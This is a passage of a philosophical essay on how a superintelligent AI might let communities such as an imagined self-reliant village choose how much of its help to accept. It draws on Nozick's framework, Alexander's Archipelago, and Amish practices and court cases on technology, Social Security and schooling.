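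This gets worse as the promise gets longer. At forty, Daniel may be certain that he wants to be self-reliant at sixty, but by then he could be a different sort of man, with a bad back and a promise he no longer believes in. A one-year promise is much easier to defend, because he probably won't change much before it ends. But he would have to renew it every spring, and each time other people could ask him to justify it again. For Daniel, a year seems about right for food, with no promise about medicine.

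His promise also can't settle what happens to people who never made it, such as his six-year-old.

### Deciding which choices count

An AI that lets people choose isn't fully neutral between Marta and Daniel, because it can't protect every choice. Turning on a streetlight, for example, takes away somebody's chance to walk home in the dark, and the AI has to decide which losses like this matter.

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the question by counting all possible goals equally, but the count depends on how someone lists them. If the list has 500 entries for colours Daniel could paint his barn and one for "build the barn with my neighbours because we need one another", a paint machine that ended barn-raising would look like a great gain. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a poor choice of goals, or of how finely to divide the world, could mislead the AI.

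Giving some goals more weight would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. Such a list may cover Marta's goals quite well, but Daniel's are less common, so they could get little weight or be left out. The majority's goals would then take priority over his without a vote.

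Philosophers who value free choice face the same problem. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that autonomy can make people's lives go better and asks which range of options is best for them. He argues that we should look for the best range rather than just an adequate one, and that both standards are more demanding than people usually think. Meeting either standard requires an opinion about what makes a life go well.

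Some people don't want choice to be as wide as possible. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. According to notes from Pomona College, Gerald Dworkin objected that most of us want less liberty than that, since we want to restrict things like drug use and pollution. The villager who thinks a machine should rescue nobody would agree with him. An AI that lets everyone choose whether to be rescued rejects the villager's view of how people should live, even if it never says so.

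Opt-in assistance still imposes less on the villager than his rule would impose on Marta. That is a good reason to prefer opt-in assistance, but it isn't a neutral one, because it relies on the value of running your own life.

The AI could reduce its influence by asking people which options they want kept open. Marta might want every kind of help available at any hour. Daniel might ask for medicine on demand, machinery at a year's notice and no offers of food before the harvest. This would suit him much better than a permanent safety net or an irreversible exit. However, he would still know that he could have chosen a different arrangement, and he would still live among neighbours who could have the AI bring in their hay in a morning.

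## Communities that set their own level: Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago

Daniel can refuse the AI's machines by himself, but if he wants to live among people who need one another's help to raise their barns, his neighbours have to refuse the machines too.

Suppose forty households raise barns together and all of them like the custom. One family's barn burns down during haymaking, and a machine could replace it overnight. Using the machine is worth 3 points to that family, but each time a family does so, the custom weakens and all forty households lose half a point. The family still has a net gain of 2.5 points. If all forty do the same, each gains 3 points and loses 20 (40 × 0.5), even though none of them wanted barn-raising to end.

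Daniel's yearly promise not to ask for help can't prevent this, because it binds only him. The households need a common rule, like the ones Amish communities use to limit technology.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more general version of this point in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). When he was on a diet, he cringed whenever a colleague left an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, because he knew he would take one. Telling him he was free not to didn't help. He thinks some people would reasonably want to live where nobody leaves doughnuts lying around, though he doesn't conclude that anyone should ban them.

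### Worlds that anyone may leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks what the best possible world could be when people want different things. He imagines that you could create any world you like, with any inhabitants, and live in it. Every rational creature there would have the same power, so anyone who disliked your world could leave for one of their own. Worlds would keep forming and emptying, and Nozick asks what the lasting ones would have in common.

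Nozick calls a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. You might prefer a world where everyone waits on you, but it doesn't count because your servants would leave.

A stable world also has no tyrant, because everyone else could imagine the same world without him. More generally, it contains no group whose members would all do better by themselves, because they would leave. The villager who thinks a machine should rescue nobody could imagine a world without rescues, but he couldn't keep Marta in it. Nozick calls a world an "east-berlin" if some people may not leave it for others they can imagine, and global restraint would make the whole planet an east-berlin for Marta.

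Being free to leave also gives people bargaining power. Suppose a blacksmith's work is worth $30,000 a year to each of several worlds. If one offers him $20,000, another can offer $25,000 and still gain, so he should end up with close to $30,000. Nozick concludes that people in a stable world receive roughly what they contribute, unless everyone there prefers some other rule, such as equal shares.

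The argument would fail if you could imagine contented slaves, since they would never want to leave. Nozick therefore forbids you to design inhabitants whose strongest wish is to live in your world. A superintelligence that brought up children could break this rule in real life. It could raise some to love having everything provided and others to love hardship, and neither group would leave its community. For people's choices to mean something, the AI would have to avoid shaping them in advance.

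Stable worlds might not exist. If each person's units of happiness equal the number of people in their world, so that each gets 100 in a world of 100 and 101 in a world of 101, people will always leave for a larger world. Nozick also accepts that a stable world isn't necessarily good, since its inhabitants might all favour an atrocious principle.

### From imaginary worlds to real communities

Nozick argues that the nearest real equivalent is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, shape as they wish and leave when they like. Nobody may force a vision of the good life on anyone else. He calls this arrangement the framework and writes that "utopia is meta-utopia", meaning a setting in which people can try out their own utopias.

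Nozick argues for the framework mainly from how different people are. He gives a long list that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, the Buddha and the reader's parents, then challenges the reader to describe one society that would be best for all of them. The reader would have to decide whether it would be luxurious or austere, whether life would be secure or have dangers and chances for heroism, and how much gadgets would matter. Nozick finds it incredible that one set of answers could suit everyone. People who value the same things also weigh them differently. Marta and Daniel both like comfort and being good at something, but they would give up very different amounts of one for the other.

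Nozick doubts that anybody could work out in advance which kind of society is best, even if one kind were best for everyone. He prefers what he calls a filter device, in which people try many communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Extrapolating people's volitions is closer to his "design device", because the AI works out the answer before anyone has lived with it. Under Nozick's framework, one town could accept everything from the AI, another only medicine, and people could see how each turned out. The filter might still keep the wrong communities. After twenty years in a town where the AI provides everything, some people may stay because they no longer know how to live anywhere else.

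Many communities would be much less free than the framework. Nozick thinks the founders of a small communist community may refuse to let a member stay while opting out of equal sharing, even if they could easily arrange it. Exempting one person can change the character of the group. Similarly, Daniel's village could tell its members to bring in the hay by hand or live somewhere else.

Nozick would not let a nation do this, because its citizens may only know that someone has a machine, whereas villagers have to look at the one in the next field. He accepts that this knowledge can make people very unhappy, but denies that it harms them or violates their rights. The villager's distress at Marta's rescue therefore gives him no claim against her.

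The villager would force everyone into one pattern of life, so Nozick would call him an imperialistic utopian. A missionary utopian also wants everyone to live one way but relies on persuasion. An existential utopian only wants the life he favours to exist somewhere. Daniel is an existential utopian, since one valley is enough for him. Nozick admits that the framework won't satisfy imperialistic utopians.

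Nozick points out four ways in which real communities differ from the imaginary worlds. You can't create the neighbours you would like, communities interfere with one another, moving and finding out about other places take resources, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. A superintelligence could do a lot about the last three by settling disputes, moving people for free and telling them honestly what life is like elsewhere.

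The shortage of neighbours is harder to fix. If only twelve people on Earth want to farm with horses and share their harvests, the AI can't turn them into a village of forty. It could send machines that look and act like neighbours, but they wouldn't need Daniel.

### Alexander's islands

Alexander gives the central authority more to do. In his story, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians start one colony, people who want every film to have strong minority characters start another, and people who want to lose weight start a third. Each colony has a charter and usually admits only those who accept it. A colony may be a democracy or an absolute monarchy.

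The colonies share a united government called UniGov and contribute to its army, which stops any colony from invading another. If one colony's carbon emissions threaten to destroy others, UniGov makes that colony stop. UniGov also lets each colony decide how much contact to have with outside media and technology, so nobody may import televisions into a colony that wants to live without modern technology.

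UniGov's most important job is to protect children. Alexander imagines a Christian couple whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island, and UniGov will punish anyone who tries to stop her. But an abused child may not know that she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on how people bring up children. It also requires every child to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other colonies and how to reach them. The class covers the capital, which takes anyone, and the offer of a ship for those who want to start a new colony.

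People could exploit the right to leave. Parents might move to a colony with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. UniGov might make them pay higher taxes after they leave, to support the colony. But a lesbian who had escaped a colony that oppressed her would then be subsidizing it, so Alexander suggests that the money might go to UniGov instead.

Alexander doesn't think the real world could become an archipelago any time soon, partly because it has no vast unsettled frontier. He also doubts how much the right to leave achieves, and quotes his own earlier question, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" Americans can move to Canada or to any of fifty states with different laws, but very few do for political reasons, because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are.

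### A sick child in the village

Neither Nozick nor Alexander discusses how much help a community should take from an AI, but we can apply their rules to two places in the same valley. Daniel lives in a village of forty households that has turned down the AI's food, machinery and medicine. Marta lives in a town a few miles away where the AI provides everything.

If Daniel's six-year-old daughter gets appendicitis, she needs an operation that the village can't perform. Daniel joined the village knowing the risks, but she was born there. She is too young to judge the village's rules or ask for a ticket to Marta's town, and a right to leave at eighteen won't help her if she dies first. The AI therefore has a very strong reason to operate, whatever the village has decided.

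This goes further than Nozick's state, which protects people from one another. It is closer to Alexander's laws on bringing up children, although he was thinking about abuse and doesn't mention parents who refuse medicine.

A rule that the AI treats any child facing death or permanent injury would not change village life very much. Daniel would still have cows to milk every morning. If the village has fifty children and one in a hundred each year gets something the village can't treat, the AI would step in about once every two years.

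Food is a harder case. Hunger can also injure a child for life, so if the harvest fails, the same rule requires the AI to feed the children. That takes away the responsibility Daniel valued most. But he can have that responsibility only if his daughter might go hungry, and she hasn't agreed to that risk.

The villagers could need the AI less often by keeping a year's grain in a common store. Suppose one harvest in ten fails, independently of the others, and one good year refills the store. The village would then run out of food about once in a hundred years instead of once in ten. Daniel's neighbours would feed his daughter in most bad years, which is much closer to what he wanted.

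The village would also have to let its children learn about Marta's town. Nozick expected some parents to resist such lessons, for example about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives. Parents would have a better reason to worry if a superintelligence did the teaching, because it could probably talk most children into leaving or staying. The lesson might be fairer if a person from the town gave it and the village could send someone to answer.

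### Leaving and coming back

Ruth, who is thirty and has lived in the village all her life, wants to leave. She has no savings because the villagers own the land together, and she has few skills besides farming. In Alexander's archipelago she would get a free ticket and then have to find work. In Marta's town she wouldn't need work, so leaving would be much easier for her than for most people who want to leave a poor village today. She would need more help to move somewhere people still earn their living, and the AI could teach her a trade before she went.

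Ruth may owe the village something. Nozick mentions a person whose community paid for his education because he had agreed to use it there. If the village sent Ruth away for two years to train as a vet on those terms, it would lose its vet as well as the money if she left. The AI could easily repay the village, but the village has little use for the AI's money. The village might ask Ruth to stay until she has trained someone else. Requiring a few months' notice seems fair, but if she had to give five years' notice, she would hardly have a right to leave.

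The ticket can't replace what Ruth leaves behind, such as her mother, so the AI shouldn't assume that everyone who stays is content. It could make leaving less final by bringing Ruth home for visits, if the village allowed it.

Some people will want to move from the town to the village. Marta's grandson may decide at twenty that he wants to farm. He has plenty of money but no farming skills, and he isn't used to early mornings or physical work. While he learns, he will eat more than he produces. The village may still take him, because it needs young people. But it might turn away a stranger as ill as Marta's father was, since its members would have to nurse him themselves. The town can take in anyone, because the AI does the nursing. Over time, people who need a lot of care could end up in towns like Marta's, even if some of them would have preferred the village.

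The right to leave creates another difficulty for Daniel, because Marta's town is a safety net. If he can spend a hungry winter there and come home in the spring, his family's food no longer depends much on his planting. He should keep his right to leave, but the village can decide whom it admits, so it could make anyone who leaves wait five years to return. Daniel would then have a strong reason to plant, because he might lose his farm if the harvest failed, but he and his family could still survive by moving to the town.

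Free travel could also make the village fail. Nozick warns that when we can't meet every condition of his model, meeting as many as possible may not be best. In his imaginary worlds, you can always find new companions. But in the valley, if a barn-raising needs twenty households and twenty-one of the forty leave, the other nineteen lose the custom. This is a reason for villages to be larger than they need to be, or to share barn-raisings with villages like theirs, though it doesn't justify keeping anyone from leaving.

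The village may change even if nobody leaves. Suppose that after ten years most of its members vote to let the AI plough. If Daniel objects, telling him to leave is harsher than telling him not to join would have been, because he has spent a decade there. Nozick suggests that members could write compensation for such changes into the contract when they join. Daniel would probably ask for land, so that he and anyone else who voted against the change could start again.

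### What crosses the boundary

The town's technology will affect the village even if the town doesn't mean it to. If the AI diverts the river to water the town's gardens, Daniel's fields will dry out. Alexander's rule about emissions clearly covers this, so the AI would have to leave the village its water. His rule about unwanted technology would also keep the town's delivery machines from flying over the village and offering people lunch.

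Benefits cross the boundary too. If the AI wipes out a crop disease in the town, Daniel's wheat will do better even though he never asked for help. He probably shouldn't mind, because his harvest still depends on his work. If the AI kept the disease alive in his valley just to respect his wishes, it would be arranging his difficulties for him, which seems much worse.

Trade is harder to deal with. Suppose the village sells cheese and uses the money to buy steel for its ploughs. Once the AI gives everyone in the town excellent free cheese, the village can't sell its own. The town hasn't polluted or stolen anything, and forbidding it to make cheese would impose Daniel's way of life on Marta. The village could trade with other self-reliant communities instead, and one of them might make steel. Without such partners, it would have to give up steel ploughs or accept something from the AI. To be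 self-reliant, a community of forty households may therefore need a network of perhaps thousands of people who want the same.

Some of the village's choices affect the town. If the villagers refuse vaccines, they could spread an infection, but the AI can protect everyone in the town without treating anyone in the village. Because the AI provides fully for Marta, Daniel's refusal is less dangerous to her, and the AI has less reason to overrule him.

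Knowledge is the hardest thing to keep out. The villagers can ban screens, but at night they can see the town's lights from the ridge. Alexander would let them choose how much contact to have, and they could move to a more remote valley. But if they asked the AI to make them forget that the town exists, they would give up the right to leave, because nobody can choose to go to a place they don't know about.

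### Protection that no village can refuse

Forty households with pitchforks can't defend themselves against a group with advanced weapons, let alone against another superintelligence. In Alexander's Archipelago, each colony contributes to a common army. But the AI in the valley needs nothing that Daniel's village could contribute, so it would protect the village without getting anything in return.

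It would be hard to let the village refuse the AI's protection. If an attacker took the valley, he could use it as a base against the town, and the children and anyone who wanted to leave would have no one to appeal to. Because the AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, even in Daniel's barn, the village couldn't choose a different protector either.

So even where every community sets its own level of help, a small amount of help is the same for all of them. The AI defends them, settles their disputes, looks after children in danger and gets people out who want to leave. No community can opt out of this, because the other communities' choices depend on it. The villager who wants no machine to rescue anyone therefore couldn't have that even in a village where everyone agreed with him.

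Nozick saw that the framework takes some choices away, but thought it should still be permanently voluntary. Individuals could sign away their own freedom, but not that of the next generation. He was less sure how to control a central authority powerful enough to do its job, and referred readers to the usual work on federations and checks and balances. That work helps less when the authority is a superintelligence. If a government oppresses one region, other regions can resist it or withhold taxes, but forty villages could not stop an AI that decided to feed them all for their own good, so the limits on its power would have to be built into its goals.

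A village can also come to resent its protector. The inhabitants of Alexander's islands are proud of UniGov because it lets them stay different from one another. Daniel might likewise be proud of an AI that kept invaders out and stayed away from his fields, but he would find that harder if it came into his kitchen every week to check what the children had eaten.

### Whether the village is only a stage set

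Some people would find such a village faintly ridiculous. In an online discussion of CEV, one commenter thought they would rather be extinct than live a cartoon version of a centuries-old life in a community that an AI guards from harsh realities. Daniel's great-grandfather farmed without free surgery in a nearby town or a superintelligence watching over the valley in case his barn burned down, so on this view Daniel is only acting the part of a farmer.

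Someone replied that avoiding a new technology just because it makes life too easy is also rather like living in a false and outdated world. That is a fair objection to the commenter, but it doesn't help Daniel, who is avoiding the technology for roughly that reason.

A better reply is that larger powers have always sheltered small communities. A farmer in a peaceful country today relies on an army he never sees, and an ambulance would come if he fell off his roof. Nobody says he is pretending to farm. His crop is real because it grows if he tends it and dies if he doesn't, and the same is true of Daniel's. Daniel also isn't trying to copy his great-grandfather, who would probably have welcomed a surgeon.

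The objection would succeed if the AI managed the difficulties that it claims to leave alone. If it sent rain whenever Daniel was about to lose heart, or let one calf die each spring to keep the village serious, it would be staging his life without his knowledge. The AI has to leave the weather alone, even in a year when one extra shower would save the village.

The village's distance from Marta's town also matters. Daniel may be able to work all summer without thinking about the town, but if the harvest fails, he will know that he could end his family's hunger by walking a few miles. He will then be going hungry partly by choice, which his great-grandfather never did. For some people, this would spoil the whole life. Others would feel like a climber who knows that a helicopter could have taken her to the top and still thinks she climbed the mountain.

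## The Amish: communities that limit technology and decline public aid

The Amish have lived for generations in something like Daniel's imaginary village. They are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy while their neighbours drive cars. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 of them, 32% more than in 2017. They belong to 3,285 church districts, most with 20 to 40 households.

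The Amish have decided as communities how much outside help to accept, and they have kept to those decisions while living beside a much richer society. But nobody has offered them a machine that can do everything, and they have religious reasons for their choices that Daniel may not share.

### How a district decides about a telephone

Each district has an *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a set of usually unwritten rules about matters such as clothing, leisure and technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or computers, or take electricity from public lines. Members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and the church can discipline or excommunicate those who break that promise.

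The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), explains how the Amish change their rules, called the Ordnung. Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for them, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one that is already under way.

Districts decide much of this between meetings. Someone starts using a new device, and the neighbours discuss it and consider what nearby districts think. After a few months or years, the district may accept the device or tell the person to stop using it. A few early users can change the rule for everyone because, as Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* notes, leaders find it harder to object once most members use something.

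A district can finely adjust how much help it takes from a technology, as the Amish use of telephones shows. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels. Telephones were still useful sometimes, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. A farmer can still call a vet, but he has to walk to the booth, and the telephone can't interrupt his dinner. Some shop owners stand by an outdoor telephone each morning and advertise 6:30 to 7:00 as the best time to call.

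The Amish often let people use things they are not allowed to own. A man may hire a driver but not buy a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Outsiders sometimes call this hypocrisy. Nolt thinks it is consistent, because someone who hires a driver gives up some control and has to depend on another person.

Mobile phones were harder to deal with. Amish builders started using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines, and they seemed like a portable version of something many districts already allowed. Then the phones got internet access. In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone warned young people in Lancaster that people can't consistently make good choices alone. He thought a private screen was dangerous because it hid a person's choices from everyone else. Some districts have since replaced mobile phones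 with a cordless telephone that uses the cellular network but can't send texts or go online.

Daniel's village could treat the AI the same way. It could keep one terminal in a hut by the road, for questions about sick cows, and agree to keep machines out of the fields. Everyone would see who went to the hut and how often. This would protect the village's customs better than letting each household make private arrangements with the AI, and would help people more than a complete ban.

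### Needing one another

Nolt writes that Amish churches think the main danger of technology is that it can make individuals "self-reliant and independent". Daniel wants nearly the opposite of what these churches want, since he says his family's food should depend on his own planting. If an Amish farmer's barn burns down, his neighbours help him rebuild it, so he is less exposed to his own bad luck and mistakes than Daniel wants to be.

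The Amish way of life is closer to Daniel's other wish, to live among people who need one another. As a group, the Amish rely very little on the government but a great deal on each other, so an AI that offered an Amish farmer the means to manage entirely alone would misunderstand what he wants. The Amish are good evidence that some people will give up convenience to keep needing their neighbours, but poor evidence that people want to live by their own individual efforts.

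### Refusing public insurance

The same belief explains why the Amish refuse Social Security, the US government's system of pensions and disability benefits. They pay income, sales and property taxes, but they regard Social Security as insurance, according to Elizabethtown College's *Government*. Buying insurance would contradict their belief that God cares for them through the church, which has a duty to look after its own old and sick members.

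Congress began extending Social Security to self-employed people in 1950, and the Internal Revenue Service seized property from some Amish farmers who refused to pay into it. In 1961, the agency issued a statement acknowledging that the Amish saw the payments as "insurance premiums and not taxes", as Martin recounts in *Why Amish do not pay Social Security Taxes* (2017). After meeting Amish representatives that September, it agreed to stop the seizures until the matter was settled.

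Congress created an exemption in 1965, and GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* lists the conditions. An applicant must belong to a recognized religious sect, share its conscientious objection to public and private insurance, and give up all Social Security and Medicare benefits. The sect must have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and have long provided reasonably for its dependent members. The exemption ends if the applicant leaves the sect or no longer shares its beliefs.

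These conditions prevent people from opting out just to save money, but they would exclude Daniel's village because it is too new and its members don't share a religion. Someone who leaves the Amish at forty-five starts paying into Social Security only then, with no contributions from his exempt years.

The exemption originally covered only the self-employed, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Lee* (1982). Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed several other Amish people between 1970 and 1977 without paying Social Security taxes for them. The government billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91 of it and sued for a refund.

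The Court accepted that Lee's faith forbade him both to pay the tax and to receive the benefits, but it ruled against him. It reasoned that a national insurance system can't work if people may choose whether to contribute. If 100 workers share costs of $100,000, each pays $1,000. If the 20 who expect to need the least drop out and costs stay about the same, the other 80 have to pay $1,250 each, and some of them will want to leave too. The Court also feared that people who think war is a sin could refuse to pay part of their income tax.

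Justice Stevens agreed with the result but pointed out that the Amish were an unusual case because they would give up their benefits as well as stop contributing. Exempting more of them would therefore probably save the system money. He was more worried about the government having to judge the relative merits of different religions' claims.

Congress later exempted Amish employees of Amish employers too. Those who work for outsiders still pay 7.65% of their wages, or $3,060 a year on a salary of $40,000, for benefits their faith forbids them to accept. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) recommends letting them claim a refund. Amish leaders prefer a refund to an exemption because they worry that extra paperwork would discourage employers from hiring Amish workers.

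A superintelligence would have less reason than Congress to be strict about who can opt out. It wouldn't need Daniel's contributions to pay for Marta's care, so it could let him opt out without asking about his religion or the age of his village. It would still need to ask who looks after the villagers who can't look after themselves, which is the most sensible of Congress's conditions.

### Paying for the hospital

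The Amish go to hospital and share the cost. According to Amish Heritage's *Do Amish People Pay Taxes?*, they help one another pay medical bills and rebuild homes and farms. A small community can raise a barn by itself, but it needs help from many others to afford surgery. If a district of 30 households paid for a $200,000 operation alone, each household would owe about $6,700. The Lancaster settlement has more than 300 districts, and if all of them shared the bill, each household would owe about $22.

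Hospital care also needs surgeons, and the Old Order Amish do not allow their members to go to high school or college. They therefore depend on outsiders who have lived very differently. They also forbid military service and self-defence, so they depend on outsiders to serve in the army and police that protect them. They help pay for both through their taxes.

Free help could damage mutual aid more than expensive help does. Today, when a child is sick, the whole settlement has a reason to help pay the medical bill. If an AI cured the child for free, there would be no bill to share, and the Amish would have to find other ways to depend on one another.

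### Leaving school at fourteen

The Supreme Court settled another dispute between the Amish and the law, this time over schooling, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, and a state court convicted them. The Amish accepted primary school because it prepared children to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. They thought high school would take teenagers away when they should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism.

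Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* records that the Supreme Court sided with the parents six to one, with two justices not taking part. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Amish teenagers received an excellent practical education at home. But the ruling protected the Amish only because their way of life was a religious duty and "not merely a matter of personal preference". Daniel's village would probably lose under this rule. An AI that respected people's wishes about their own lives would have no good reason to treat a religious farmer better than Daniel.

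Wisconsin's strongest argument was that children who leave the Amish would need the extra schooling to make their way in the outside world. Burger called this highly speculative and saw "no specific evidence" that the Amish were losing people. Justice White, who agreed with the result, noted that many Amish children do leave, according to *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. If 15% leave, a family with seven children will lose about one on average. Burger may be right that a child who leaves could find work as a carpenter, but becoming a doctor would be much harder.

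The problem may be worst in the strictest communities. Johnson-Weiner (2015) argues in *Old Order Amish Education* that the Amish who most resemble the Court's description are the least able or willing to provide schooling that outsiders would consider adequate. Their children also have to adjust the most if they leave.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. He accepted the decision for one of the children, Frieda Yoder, because she had testified that she agreed with her parents, but nobody had asked the other two. Douglas thought that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that leaving school so early could shut her out of such a life for good.

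Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that the ruling didn't settle what should happen if a child wanted to go to high school and her parents refused. Justice Stewart added that nothing suggested these children disagreed with their parents, but that is weak reassurance because two of them had never had the chance to say whether they did.

It would have been better to ask the children, though a fourteen-year-old who has never been to high school can't know much about what she is refusing. LSE's *An education in diversity* (2017) argues that Amish children differ from one another and need to encounter several ways of life to find out which suits them. Burger had the opposite worry, that two more years of compulsory school would let the state largely determine a child's religion. Both concerns are reasonable, because whoever spends those years with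 teenagers will influence them.

### What it means that most of them stay

Amish children become full members only if they choose baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and about 85% or more do. Many have already tried some of what they are giving up. Peaceful Societies (2007) reported that young Amish people in Lancaster County had mobile phones and had owned cars for years before joining. Greksa (2002) describes joining as a conscious, public decision whose consequences people understand reasonably well. The 85% figure is more impressive because many people join with this experience and understanding.

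Population growth is weaker evidence of approval. Amish couples have five or more children on average. If 85% of five children stay, a couple has about four successors. If only 40% stayed, the couple would still have two, enough to keep the population roughly steady, so an Amish community could survive for centuries even if most of its children left. Growth does show that a group can opt out for a long time without collapsing, which is encouraging for Daniel.

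Retention varies widely between groups. Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* gives estimates of 97% for the strict Andy Weaver group, 86% for the Old Order and 60% for the more relaxed New Order. In MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, Kraybill suggests that strict groups keep more members because they tend to live in secluded places and their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. People in progressive groups already live much like members of related churches that allow cars, so they don't have to change much to leave. Higher retention in strict groups therefore may not show that people would prefer the strictest life after thinking it over.

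Retention can therefore rise because leaving has become harder. The sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer told The Washington Times (2012) that the gap between Amish life and the life around it is much bigger than it was a century ago. A superintelligence would make that gap far larger. If 99% of the children in Daniel's village stayed, they might have done so because they loved the village or because they couldn't imagine coping in Marta's town.

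The 85% figure is also based on who joins, so it includes a woman who is baptized at twenty and regrets it at forty. If she leaves then, she breaks her baptismal promise and may be excommunicated, and she has only eight years of schooling. She might stay because of her mother, her children or her faith, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

People born outside the community also tend to keep the life they were born into. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* reports how few outsiders have joined. Joining is difficult, so this doesn't prove that outsiders would dislike Amish life on reflection. But if staying were good evidence of what people would want with full knowledge, it would imply that nearly everyone, Amish or not, was born into the life they would want.

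That could be partly true, because people come to suit the life they grow up in. Burger wrote of Amish teenagers that "they must learn to enjoy physical labor", and many evidently do. Their enjoyment is real, and an AI should respect it. But a child who grew up in Marta's town might be just as happy without ever touching a plough, and neither could tell the AI what they would have wanted if they had grown up in the other place.
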